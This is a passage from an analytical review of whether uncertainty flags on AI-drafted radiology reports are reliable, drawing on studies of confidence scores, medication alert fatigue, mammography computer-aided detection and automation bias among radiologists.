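The fall in ECE from 0.642 to 0.106 is less impressive than it sounds. Average GREEN was about 0.25, so a model that wrote "3" on every report would have had an ECE of about 0.05, better than ConRad's, without distinguishing good reports from bad ones. The correlation of 0.431 is better evidence that the scores follow quality, but it leaves most of the variation between reports unexplained. On IU-Xray, a second collection of X-rays that ConRad had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.034, which is encouraging but calls for the same caution.

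A report-level confidence of 3 out of 10 is a predicted GREEN score of 0.3, not a 30% chance that the report is free of errors. Some evidence supports using GREEN as a target. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged 970 AI reports, ten for each of 97 examinations. Averaged by examination, GREEN had a correlation of 0.70 with the radiologists' verdicts, while CheXbert, an older tool that compares lists of findings, had a slightly negative one. But averaging over ten reports removes much of the noise that would affect a flag on a single report.

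GREEN also treats the original report as correct, which is doubtful because radiologists often disagree with one another's reports. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, radiologists rejected 30 of the 97 original reports. Radiologists also leave things out for brevity. Rabaey and colleagues give the example of a report that says "congestive heart failure" without mentioning the enlarged heart that often goes with it. A draft that also mentions the enlarged heart could lose marks.

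For single sentences, ConRad's AUROC was 0.633, against 0.558 for the prompted model. ConRad therefore gave a supported sentence higher confidence than an unsupported one 63% of the time. Bani-Harouni and colleagues then removed sentences below various confidence levels and measured precision, the share of remaining sentences that the original report supports.

| Sentences kept | Number | Precision |
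|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 0.421 |
| Confidence 6 or above | 4,634 | 0.471 |
| Confidence 8 or above | 2,106 | 0.560 |
| Confidence 10 | 53 | 0.642 |

Precision rises at every step, so the score is informative. But raising precision from 0.421 to 0.560 requires discarding two thirds of the sentences, including about 1,480 that the original report supports. Bani-Harouni and colleagues sensibly conclude that software should flag low-confidence sentences for review rather than delete them.

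The same table shows that a flag on every sentence with a confidence below 8 would mark 4,211 sentences. About 65% of those would be unsupported, compared with 58% of sentences marked at random. Of the sentences left unmarked, 44% would also be unsupported.

Better drafts would improve some of these numbers and worsen others. In the MAIRA-X study, reviewers wanted changes to only 2.6% of AI sentences. With errors that rare, a flag with the same sensitivity (75%) and specificity (44%) would produce about 28 false alarms for every real error it caught. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors. A stronger drafting model may also produce a better uncertainty score, but this isn't guaranteed.

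The researchers also checked ConRad against three human raters, who scored every sentence in 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". ConRad's AUROC was 0.644 when the researchers averaged the ratings for each report, and 0.610 when they counted a report as acceptable only if most raters accepted every sentence. The prompted model scored 0.519 and 0.489 on the same two measures. With only 50 reports, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.610 is at least 0.15 either way, so the result is consistent with either a useful score or chance.

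All of these figures would need to be measured again whenever the drafting model is updated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) cites evidence that further training on radiology data tends to make a model more accurate but often makes its confidence less well calibrated.

### Statistical guarantees

In conformal prediction, the software generates several candidate reports and returns a set of them that should, with a chosen probability, contain at least one acceptable report. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested this with ten candidates per examination and a target of 70%. One method returned about five reports and reached 67% to 68% by the radiologists' standard. Another exceeded the target but returned nearly all ten. A radiologist wants one draft to edit, and reading five would take longer than dictating a report.

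The guarantee also applies only to the definition of "acceptable" that the developer used for calibration. In that test, the definition came from CheXbert, whose scores did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgments.

Guarantees are more practical for a single measurement. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran, 2026) puts a range around the volume of each part of a brain tumour, designed to contain the true volume 90% of the time. The software labels a measurement high confidence if the range is narrower than 35% of the estimated volume, and low confidence if it is wider than 60%. Readers can check what these labels mean, unlike with most confidence labels.

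### The confidence label in Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.ai took a different approach in Harrison.Rad 1.5, which it described in July 2026. Mall and colleagues compute confidence from three internal signals, all measured at the last token of an answer. The first two involve attention, the weights that control how much each earlier token or part of the image contributes to the next token. The first signal is how widely the attention is spread, and the second is how much the model's parallel attention units, called heads, differ from one another. The third is how unevenly the size of the hidden state changes from layer to layer. The software calculates uncertainty as a weighted sum of the three signals, subtracts it from one to get the confidence, and displays the result as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW.

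Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the image contains. They make attention look concentrated, which inflates confidence. To correct for this, the software removes them, recalculates confidence, and shows both values. In an example with a mass in the left lung, confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

Mall and colleagues say that the score is not yet calibrated and is only a relative indicator of trust. They give no ECE or AUROC for it, so the evidence consists of worked examples, in which the corrected values are very close together. The lung mass scored 0.79, then 0.80 when the user asked whether the model was sure of the mass's size. Four answers about an ankle fracture scored between 0.80 and 0.82. Röntgen's 1890s X-ray of a hand, an unusual and degraded image, scored 0.76.

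Mall and colleagues take the steady score under questioning as a sign of genuine certainty, but a score that hardly varies in general would also stay steady. The score's drop for Röntgen's hand is in the right direction, but the model's answer there was correct. A flag needs a score that falls when the answer is wrong.

In their last example, by contrast, they used an image generator to make a chest X-ray with an apple inside the chest. Harrison.Rad 1.5 reported the apple as a left breast prosthesis, with high confidence, and did not change its answer when challenged. The three signals measure whether the model's internal computation has settled on an answer, and that answer can be wrong.

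### A second model that checks the draft

A separate model can check the draft against the image. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a checker on more than 27 million deliberately false findings. They made these by taking true findings from radiologists' reports and reversing them, moving them to another part of the image, or replacing them with findings the patient did not have. The checker learned to judge whether a finding was real and to draw a box around it.

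The checker classified at least 90% of findings correctly on each of four datasets, but false findings far outnumbered true ones. In one dataset about 92% were false, so if the test portion had the same mix, a checker that called every finding false would have scored about 92%, only slightly below the reported 94%. Mahmood and colleagues also report a near-perfect agreement of 0.997 between the checker's error scores and scores based on the true findings. Those scores appear to be averages for each drafting system, so they could help a hospital choose between products but would not show which sentence in a draft is wrong.

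The newest checker, *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026), also covers omissions. It starts from a list of 69 chest findings. For each one, MedGemma-27B answers two opposite questions about the image, such as "Is effusion present?" and "Is the chest free of effusion?". If "yes" gets a 90% probability for both questions, the finding's probability is set to 50%, which represents complete uncertainty. Another model writes five free-form descriptions of the image, and repeated mentions of a finding can raise its probability. A language model then classifies the findings as reported present, reported absent or not mentioned in the draft.

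A draft gains credit for asserting a finding to which the checker gives a probability above 75%, or for denying one below 25%, and loses credit for contradicting the image. It gains nothing for a well-supported finding that it leaves out. In one case, the checker gave effusion a probability of 80%, but the draft from the MAIRA-2 model did not mention it. A radiologist had independently marked the same omission.

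To test the checker's score, Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists log the errors in 100 AI reports. A flag has to rank drafts for different patients, so the relevant measure is how often the checker ranks the draft with fewer omissions first in a pair. It did so 64% of the time by one radiologist's count and 53% by the other's, where chance is 50%. The radiologists' own counts predicted each other's only 63% to 66% of the time, so the checker was about as good as a human reader by one count and barely better than chance by the other. Its results on invented findings were no more consistent. The checker also ignores side, severity and change over time, so it would miss pneumonia reported in the wrong lung.

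Some software sold as a checker may never analyze the image. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, built models that compare an AI statement with an existing radiology report and a cited reference text. When set to accept 90% of supported statements, the models also accepted 24% of the statements that the report contradicted. Similar models trained without contradicted statements accepted 83% of them. These tools could check a summary of a signed report, but a first draft has no signed report to compare it with.

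A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Wang and Li measured how much the errors of their six models overlapped, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), and pairs of models ranged from 0.11 to 0.82. Combining all six reduced invented findings by up to 85% but increased omissions, because a real finding that only one or two models reported could be outvoted.

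### Omissions and confident mistakes

Sentence scores and sentence flags cannot account for findings that the draft leaves out. ConRad's report-level score is somewhat better, because GREEN also falls when the draft omits findings in the original report.

Omissions are common, especially for some of the most important findings. In Wang and Li's tests, the models missed pneumothorax 71% of the time and fractures 75% of the time, although only 21 of the X-rays showed a definite pneumothorax and 18 a definite fracture.

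The drafting model's hidden states may contain some of the information missing from its report. *SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to detect 18 abnormalities from the hidden states of a model that writes CT reports. The probe's average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.739 for the finished reports. Part of that gap may arise because AUROC rewards graded scores, which the probe gives, while a report tends to either state a finding or leave it out. Even so, a product could run such a probe alongside the draft and show a prompt when the hidden states suggest an effusion that the text does not mention. *SelfCue* instead used the probe to improve the reports, and their average AUROC rose to 0.775.

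Confident mistakes are harder to detect, because every internal score depends on the model's computation looking different when it is wrong. Agreement among answers can completely fail to reveal them. Sinhal and colleagues cite a study by Sadanandan and Behzadan in which a medical model gave consistent answers to reworded questions while barely using the image. The answers were consistent because the model relied on the usual answers to such questions.

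Senoglu and colleagues tried to correct this fault through training. They showed the model each question with the real image and again with a black square in its place, and rewarded it for lowering its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell. The training helped on two of their three benchmarks. On the third, a set of expert questions that the models answered correctly only about a fifth of the time, every method they tested had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Confidence scores may therefore be least useful on the cases that the drafting model is most likely to get wrong.

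For images unlike anything in training, such as the apple, checking the input makes more sense than scoring the answer. Harrison.ai says its system rejects images it identifies as unfamiliar, so the radiologist gets no draft. Such a check only works if it recognises the image as unfamiliar, and Mall and colleagues describe their evidence on this as early and qualitative.

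## Why clinicians stop responding to alerts

A flag built on current confidence scores would often be wrong. Hospitals have decades of experience with unreliable warnings, and the best-measured are medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against rules about allergies, doses, kidney function and the patient's other drugs, and shows a warning if the order breaks one. Doctors override most of these warnings, often for good reason, but they also override many that are correct.

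### How often doctors override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may be harmful together. Doctors overrode 79.8% of these alerts in the pooled data (margin of error 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies covering more kinds of medication alert and found a similar range of override rates, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

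Some systems interrupt doctors very often. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes a Saudi system that produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Doctors overrode 95% of all its alerts.

At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for a related drug. For 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and for 52%, they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues think the software could suppress many of these alerts, but they assume, without having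 checked, that the earlier doses did no harm.

Bedside monitors can be just as noisy. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent on-screen messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 88.8% were false.

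### Which dismissals do harm

An override rate counts justified dismissals together with harmful ones. To separate them, someone has to check the patient's record and decide whether the alert was right.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed each case.

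| | Doctor heeded the alert | Doctor overrode it | Response unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Alert inappropriate | 8 | 340 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 21 | 355 | 6 | 382 |

Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and 340 of the 355 overrides (96%) were justified. It is more worrying that they overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts (54%, top row). They did take some account of the content, since they heeded 46% of the appropriate alerts and only 2% of the others.

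With only 28 appropriate alerts, the true figure could plausibly be from about 35% to 72%. Park and colleagues also sampled from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the proportions do not describe the whole system. The reviewers agreed moderately on whether an alert was appropriate (kappa 0.47) and less on whether the doctor had responded well (0.28).

Even so, this is one of the more relevant studies for uncertainty flags because its alerts were passive, as shading on a doubtful sentence would be. They appeared as a line of text beside the order and required no click, but clinicians still disregarded correct alerts.

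Park and colleagues also found that computer logs can make doctors look more responsive than they are. Some doctors deleted an order after an alert, then re-entered it within 48 hours. The deletion counted as compliance in the log, but the reviewers counted the whole episode as an override. The group's earlier study, which relied on logs, had put the override rate at 61.9%. The choice of drugs and a change in the software's rules also contributed to the difference between the two studies' rates.

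Estimates from other hospitals vary too widely to support a single figure for harmful overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides were inappropriate, depending on the study. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers accepted 63% to 100% of overrides for allergy alerts, but 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Two of their studies, both in intensive care, put the acceptable share for interaction alerts at 0% and 82%. Doctors in two intensive care units are unlikely to differ that much, so the reviewers' criteria probably explain much of the gap.

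Overrides of kidney alerts, which warn that a patient's kidneys may not clear a drug properly, are more worrying. *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only 2.2% of these overrides were appropriate at one large US teaching hospital. The hospital's overall override rate, 73.3%, was unremarkable and did not reveal the problem.

Only five of the 44 studies O'Sullivan and colleagues examined assessed clinical outcomes. Masud and colleagues cite an intensive care study that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

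Alerts can still be worth having when doctors dismiss most of them. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a large evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with medication alerts reduces medication errors. But the yield per alert is low. A US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that set off alerts, described in Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026), estimated that the alerts had prevented 402 adverse drug events, or about one for every 700 of those prescriptions.

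### Matching responses to reliability

The simplest explanation for overrides is that people learn how often an alarm is right and respond about that often. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Students worked on a demanding computer task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. Psychologists call the loss of trust behind probability matching the cry-wolf effect.

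Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the flag marked 160, and 70 of those contained a significant error, a PPV of 44%. A radiologist who checked a random 44% of the flags would reach only about 31 of the 70 errors. Checking every flag would be better if missing an error is much worse than spending time on a check. If it is 20 times as bad, every flag is worth checking when the PPV is above 5% and none is when the PPV is below 5%, so checking a fixed fraction of identical flags is never the best policy.

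The emergency department figures fit matching surprisingly well, since doctors heeded 5.5% of the alerts and 7.3% were appropriate. But unlike the students, the doctors could read each alert, think about the patient and pick out some of the useful alerts, so they were not choosing at random.

Nurses seem to have different expectations for different alarms. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017), in *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time*, filmed care on a children's ward where only about 0.5% of alarms needed action. The typical response took 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They also responded about twice as fast if the same child had already had an alarm that needed action. Radiologists might likewise learn to trust flags on some findings and dismiss flags on others. An average PPV across all flags would hide that difference.

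### Repetition, workload and habit

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared other explanations using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts, so the reminders are a better test of these explanations.

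Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given one. If that pattern held, acceptance would be about two thirds lower with three extra reminders per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats.

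General workload, measured by the number of visits a clinician handled in a year, made no detectable difference. But it is hard to tell from yearly totals whether a clinician responds differently at the end of a long shift. On Bonafide's ward, nurses took about 15% longer to respond with each hour of the shift. A radiologist working through an evening backlog is closer to the situation of those nurses.

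Evidence is mixed on whether people respond less to an alert simply because it is no longer new. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in response. They also cite a study of alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed a hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts. The number of alerts a doctor receives probably matters more than how long the alerts have been in use, although doctors who receive many alerts may also receive worse ones.

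The best evidence on habit comes from *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 66,049 appearances of one alert at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert asked doctors to reconsider a urinary catheter that had been in place for a long time, and they dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They did so within three seconds in 72.5% of all appearances and within one second in about 13%, which is too fast to read it. The average time doctors spent on the alert fell from 5.9 seconds the first time they saw it to 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

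The researchers gave each doctor a habit score, updated after every alert:

new habit = old habit + α × (action − old habit)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, a doctor who starts with a score of 0 and dismisses ten alerts in a row reaches 0.65. Responding properly to the next alert lowers the score only to 0.59. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

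This is strong evidence that doctors come to dismiss alerts quickly and repeatedly, but weaker evidence that they do so without thinking. The alert returned each time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone gave a reason for keeping the catheter or ordered its removal. A doctor who had decided on Monday that the catheter was necessary could sensibly dismiss the same alert in a second on Tuesday. Repeating the alert also inflates the dismissal rate, because a doctor who dismissed it ten times and then dealt with it would have a rate of 91%.

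Clinicians describe clicking through alerts by reflex. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, participants said they had read alerts carefully at first and later relied on shortcuts. One said, "you just click through them automatically". Some broke the habit after changing jobs or making a mistake.

Override rates vary with the patient, though, so overriding is not purely a reflex. In an emergency department with 102,887 alerts, doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) write in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that if doctors mostly override one type of alert wrongly, they may be misjudging that type or finding its wording unclear, and a general cut in alerts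 would not help.

Low reliability and repetition are the best supported of these explanations. Habit then makes it harder to get doctors to respond again, because those who no longer read an alert will not notice that it has improved.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes two kinds of trust. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, as when a radiologist rechecks a flagged sentence. Reliance means relaxing when the alarm is silent, as when the radiologist reads unflagged sentences faster.

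In the simplest account, false alarms make clinicians less likely to respond to flags (compliance), and missed errors make them less likely to trust unflagged text (reliance). Radiologists who keep finding errors in unflagged sentences go back to reading everything carefully. Lower reliance can therefore be healthy, although the extra reading takes up some of the time that drafting was supposed to save.

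Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether compliance (responding to an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) are separate in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students steered a moving target while an automated aid watched for faults in a simulated system. The aid tended to raise false alarms for some students and to miss faults for others. Misses mainly reduced reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

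This suggests that radiologists could stop trusting a flag altogether if it raises many false alarms. They would ignore the flag when it appeared and would not be reassured when it didn't, which is at least safer than ignoring flags while still trusting unflagged text.

Clinical work may not produce that safer outcome, because radiologists notice false flags more easily than missed errors. A false flag is obvious as soon as the radiologist looks at the image. An error in an unflagged sentence comes to light only if the radiologist checks the sentence anyway, or if someone discovers it after the report is signed. Unlike students in an experiment, who soon learn that an aid has missed a fault, a radiologist may never find out. Compliance with flags could therefore decline within weeks while unjustified reliance on unflagged sentences persists.

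### The precedent in mammography

Radiologists have already used software that marks images for a second look. Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, which the FDA first approved in 1998, marked areas that might be cancer. The radiologist was supposed to read the images first, then turn on the marks and look again at each marked area.

Early systems typically placed two to four marks on each four-image examination, or 2,000 to 4,000 marks per 1,000 women. About five of those women would have cancer. Even if the software marked every cancer on two images, only ten marks would be correct, a positive predictive value of 0.5% at best.

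*Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) reports on 12,860 examinations at a Texas breast centre. The radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the software's marks. Reviewing the marks still raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. For a careful team that used the tool as intended, the additional cancers found made the many dismissals well worthwhile.

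Larger studies of ordinary practice were much less encouraging. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) compared results at 43 US centres, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that change could have been due to chance.

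*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 later mammograms. By then most US centres used CAD. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without it. Neither of these larger studies assigned centres or patients to CAD at random, but together they make a large benefit in routine use unlikely.

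The software often found cancers that people had overlooked, so poor detection does not fully explain the result. In *Clinically Missed Cancer* (2012), Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues gave eight radiologists mammograms that included cancers missed in practice. The radiologists ignored about seven in ten of the marks that correctly pointed to a cancer. After seeing so many marks on normal tissue, radiologists may give little weight to a correct one, especially when the cancer is subtle enough that someone has already missed it.

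### How far the comparison with flags goes

Like these older warnings, uncertainty flags on good drafts would mostly be false alarms. For drafts as good as MAIRA-X's, the earlier estimate of about 28 false flags for every real error means a PPV of around 3.4%. That is at least seven times the PPV of early CAD, but only about half the share of appropriate alerts in the Seoul emergency department.

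Flags have some advantages over drug alerts. Responding to a drug alert may mean finding an alternative drug or calling a colleague, whereas a radiologist who sees a flag already has the image open and can recheck the sentence in seconds. Flags also mark possible errors in text that software wrote rather than in a doctor's own decision. Radiologists may find that easier to accept, though nobody has shown that they do.

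Exact repeats of a flag should be less common too, because each examination produces a new draft. Intensive care is an exception, because a patient there may have a chest X-ray every day, and the same harmless shadow could trigger the same flag each time. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest suppressing such a flag once a radiologist has resolved it, unless the finding changes.

Flags are worse in two respects. CAD could point to a cancer that the radiologist had overlooked, but a sentence flag cannot point to a finding that the draft omits. Flags also tend to give less information. A drug alert names the allergy or interaction, so the doctor can often judge it from memory of the patient, as the Seoul doctors did with some success. A bare uncertainty flag gives no reason, so the radiologist cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without looking back at the image. Bliss's students faced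 the same situation when they began ignoring true alarms along with false ones.

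## Why clinicians miss errors that carry no flag

An error in an unflagged sentence comes with no prompt to check it, unlike a correct flag that a radiologist sees and dismisses, so the radiologist may trust the draft when it is wrong. Researchers have studied this misplaced reliance mainly in mammography, by showing radiologists AI advice that is sometimes wrong or missing and counting their mistakes. These experiments found that it substantially harms radiologists' accuracy, but most were small and none put uncertainty flags on the sentences of a draft.

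### Cancers that the software did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Nottingham, studied the situation closest to an unflagged error. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while the researchers tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with commercial software from Lunit, which outlined any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion of cancer.

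The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. It marked a cancer correctly in 26 cases, missed a cancer in 14, marked something harmless in 14 and correctly marked nothing in six. The table shows the readers' sensitivity and specificity, not the software's.

| Software's mistake | Cases | Readers' median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
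| Marked something harmless | 14 | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the typical reader found ten when working alone but only five or six when using the software.

The false marks had no such effect, and readers did better on those cases with the software than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two with scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the software, but only two did with the software's marks in view.

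Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that radiologists' scepticism about false marks is reasonably well calibrated. That conclusion is generous, since the typical reader still wrongly recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women. However, readers' errors increased when marks were missing but not when marks were false.

One likely reason is that an experienced reader can reject a false mark on a harmless calcification in seconds, but has to search the whole image, as if the software were not there, to find anything it failed to mark.

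Trust in unmarked tissue might even explain both results. If readers become less willing to recall a woman for anything the software left unmarked, they will miss more of the cancers it missed, but also avoid some false alarms they would otherwise have raised. The low scores on some false marks may have reassured them too.

The eye-tracking data only modestly support the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers the software missed, they fixated (rested their gaze on a point) 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Over half a minute, that is about 13 fixations instead of 14, which can hardly explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. Some readers probably looked straight at a cancer and decided that, without a mark, it was not worth a recall, and telling radiologists to look longer would do little to prevent that.

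Taib and colleagues describe the study as a pilot. Every reader worked without AI first, so the results could also reflect readers becoming more reluctant to recall patients by the second round. That would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, as in the table. Hall reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a general shift, but randomizing the order would have controlled for it better.

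Forty of the 60 women had cancer, compared with roughly five in every 1,000 at screening. An unmarked mammogram was therefore far more likely to contain a cancer in this test than in practice. The readers also had little experience with AI. In a real clinic they would see hundreds of unmarked mammograms that turned out to be normal, and might come to trust the software more.

### Experience and false marks

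Other studies suggest that the contrast between false marks and missing ones is real but depends on the reader. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either one of five other radiologists or an AI system. The second readers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). With so few missed cancers, that gap could be due to chance, and a cancer that one reader has missed is probably hard for the next one too.

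The same study shows that distrust of AI can lead readers to dismiss correct findings. When the second readers knew that the first reader was an AI, they corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know who had read first. But they also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, and no correct marks by human colleagues.

False marks mislead inexperienced readers much more easily than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on brain scans. When the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without it. To reject a mark, a reader has to know what harmless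 variations look like, and the Nottingham readers had spent years learning that.

Experience protects clinicians less well against an explicit wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each experience group.

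| Radiologists | Number | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures on the left include help from correct suggestions, and the radiologists might have scored lower without that help. Still, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that overstated the suspicion of cancer, which fits the aneurysm study.

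### Explanations that persuade

Researchers in Milan tested whether showing the basis for AI advice would help. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, then with both recommendations and heatmaps (coloured overlays showing the parts of the image that most influenced the AI). The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often the radiologists followed the altered advice.

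| When the altered advice appeared | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's own decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After an initial reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Some of this is presumably ordinary disagreement. When reading alone, the radiologists were wrong in about 14% of the cases with unaltered recommendations, and neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. The heatmap round also came last, so practice with the same images may explain part of the improvement.

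The timing of the advice made surprisingly little difference. Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that trainees form their own reading before opening the AI's output, calling this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on another answer. But in his own experiment, radiologists who had already reached the right answer gave it up for a wrong one about a third of the time.

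Heatmaps show where the AI's advice comes from, but a written explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues gave ten readers 100 chest imaging cases, with a diagnosis and rationale from a language model to help them. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) reports that in one version of this help, GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right in 27%.

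Better rationales lowered by 21% the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion, but raised by 71% the odds that they would accept an incorrect one. If readers would otherwise accept 30% of incorrect suggestions, a 71% increase in the odds would bring that to about 42%. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a mass in a woman's chest wall as synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, and supported the diagnosis with a detailed account of the scan. Four of five readers accepted it.

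Expertise cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by nearly half. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* that explanations with step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while those listing possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

A draft report gives no separate rationale for its findings, but it presents them in fluent clinical prose whether they are right or wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes it as plausible that such prose increases automation bias, but identified no study that had tested this directly.

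### Errors planted in drafts

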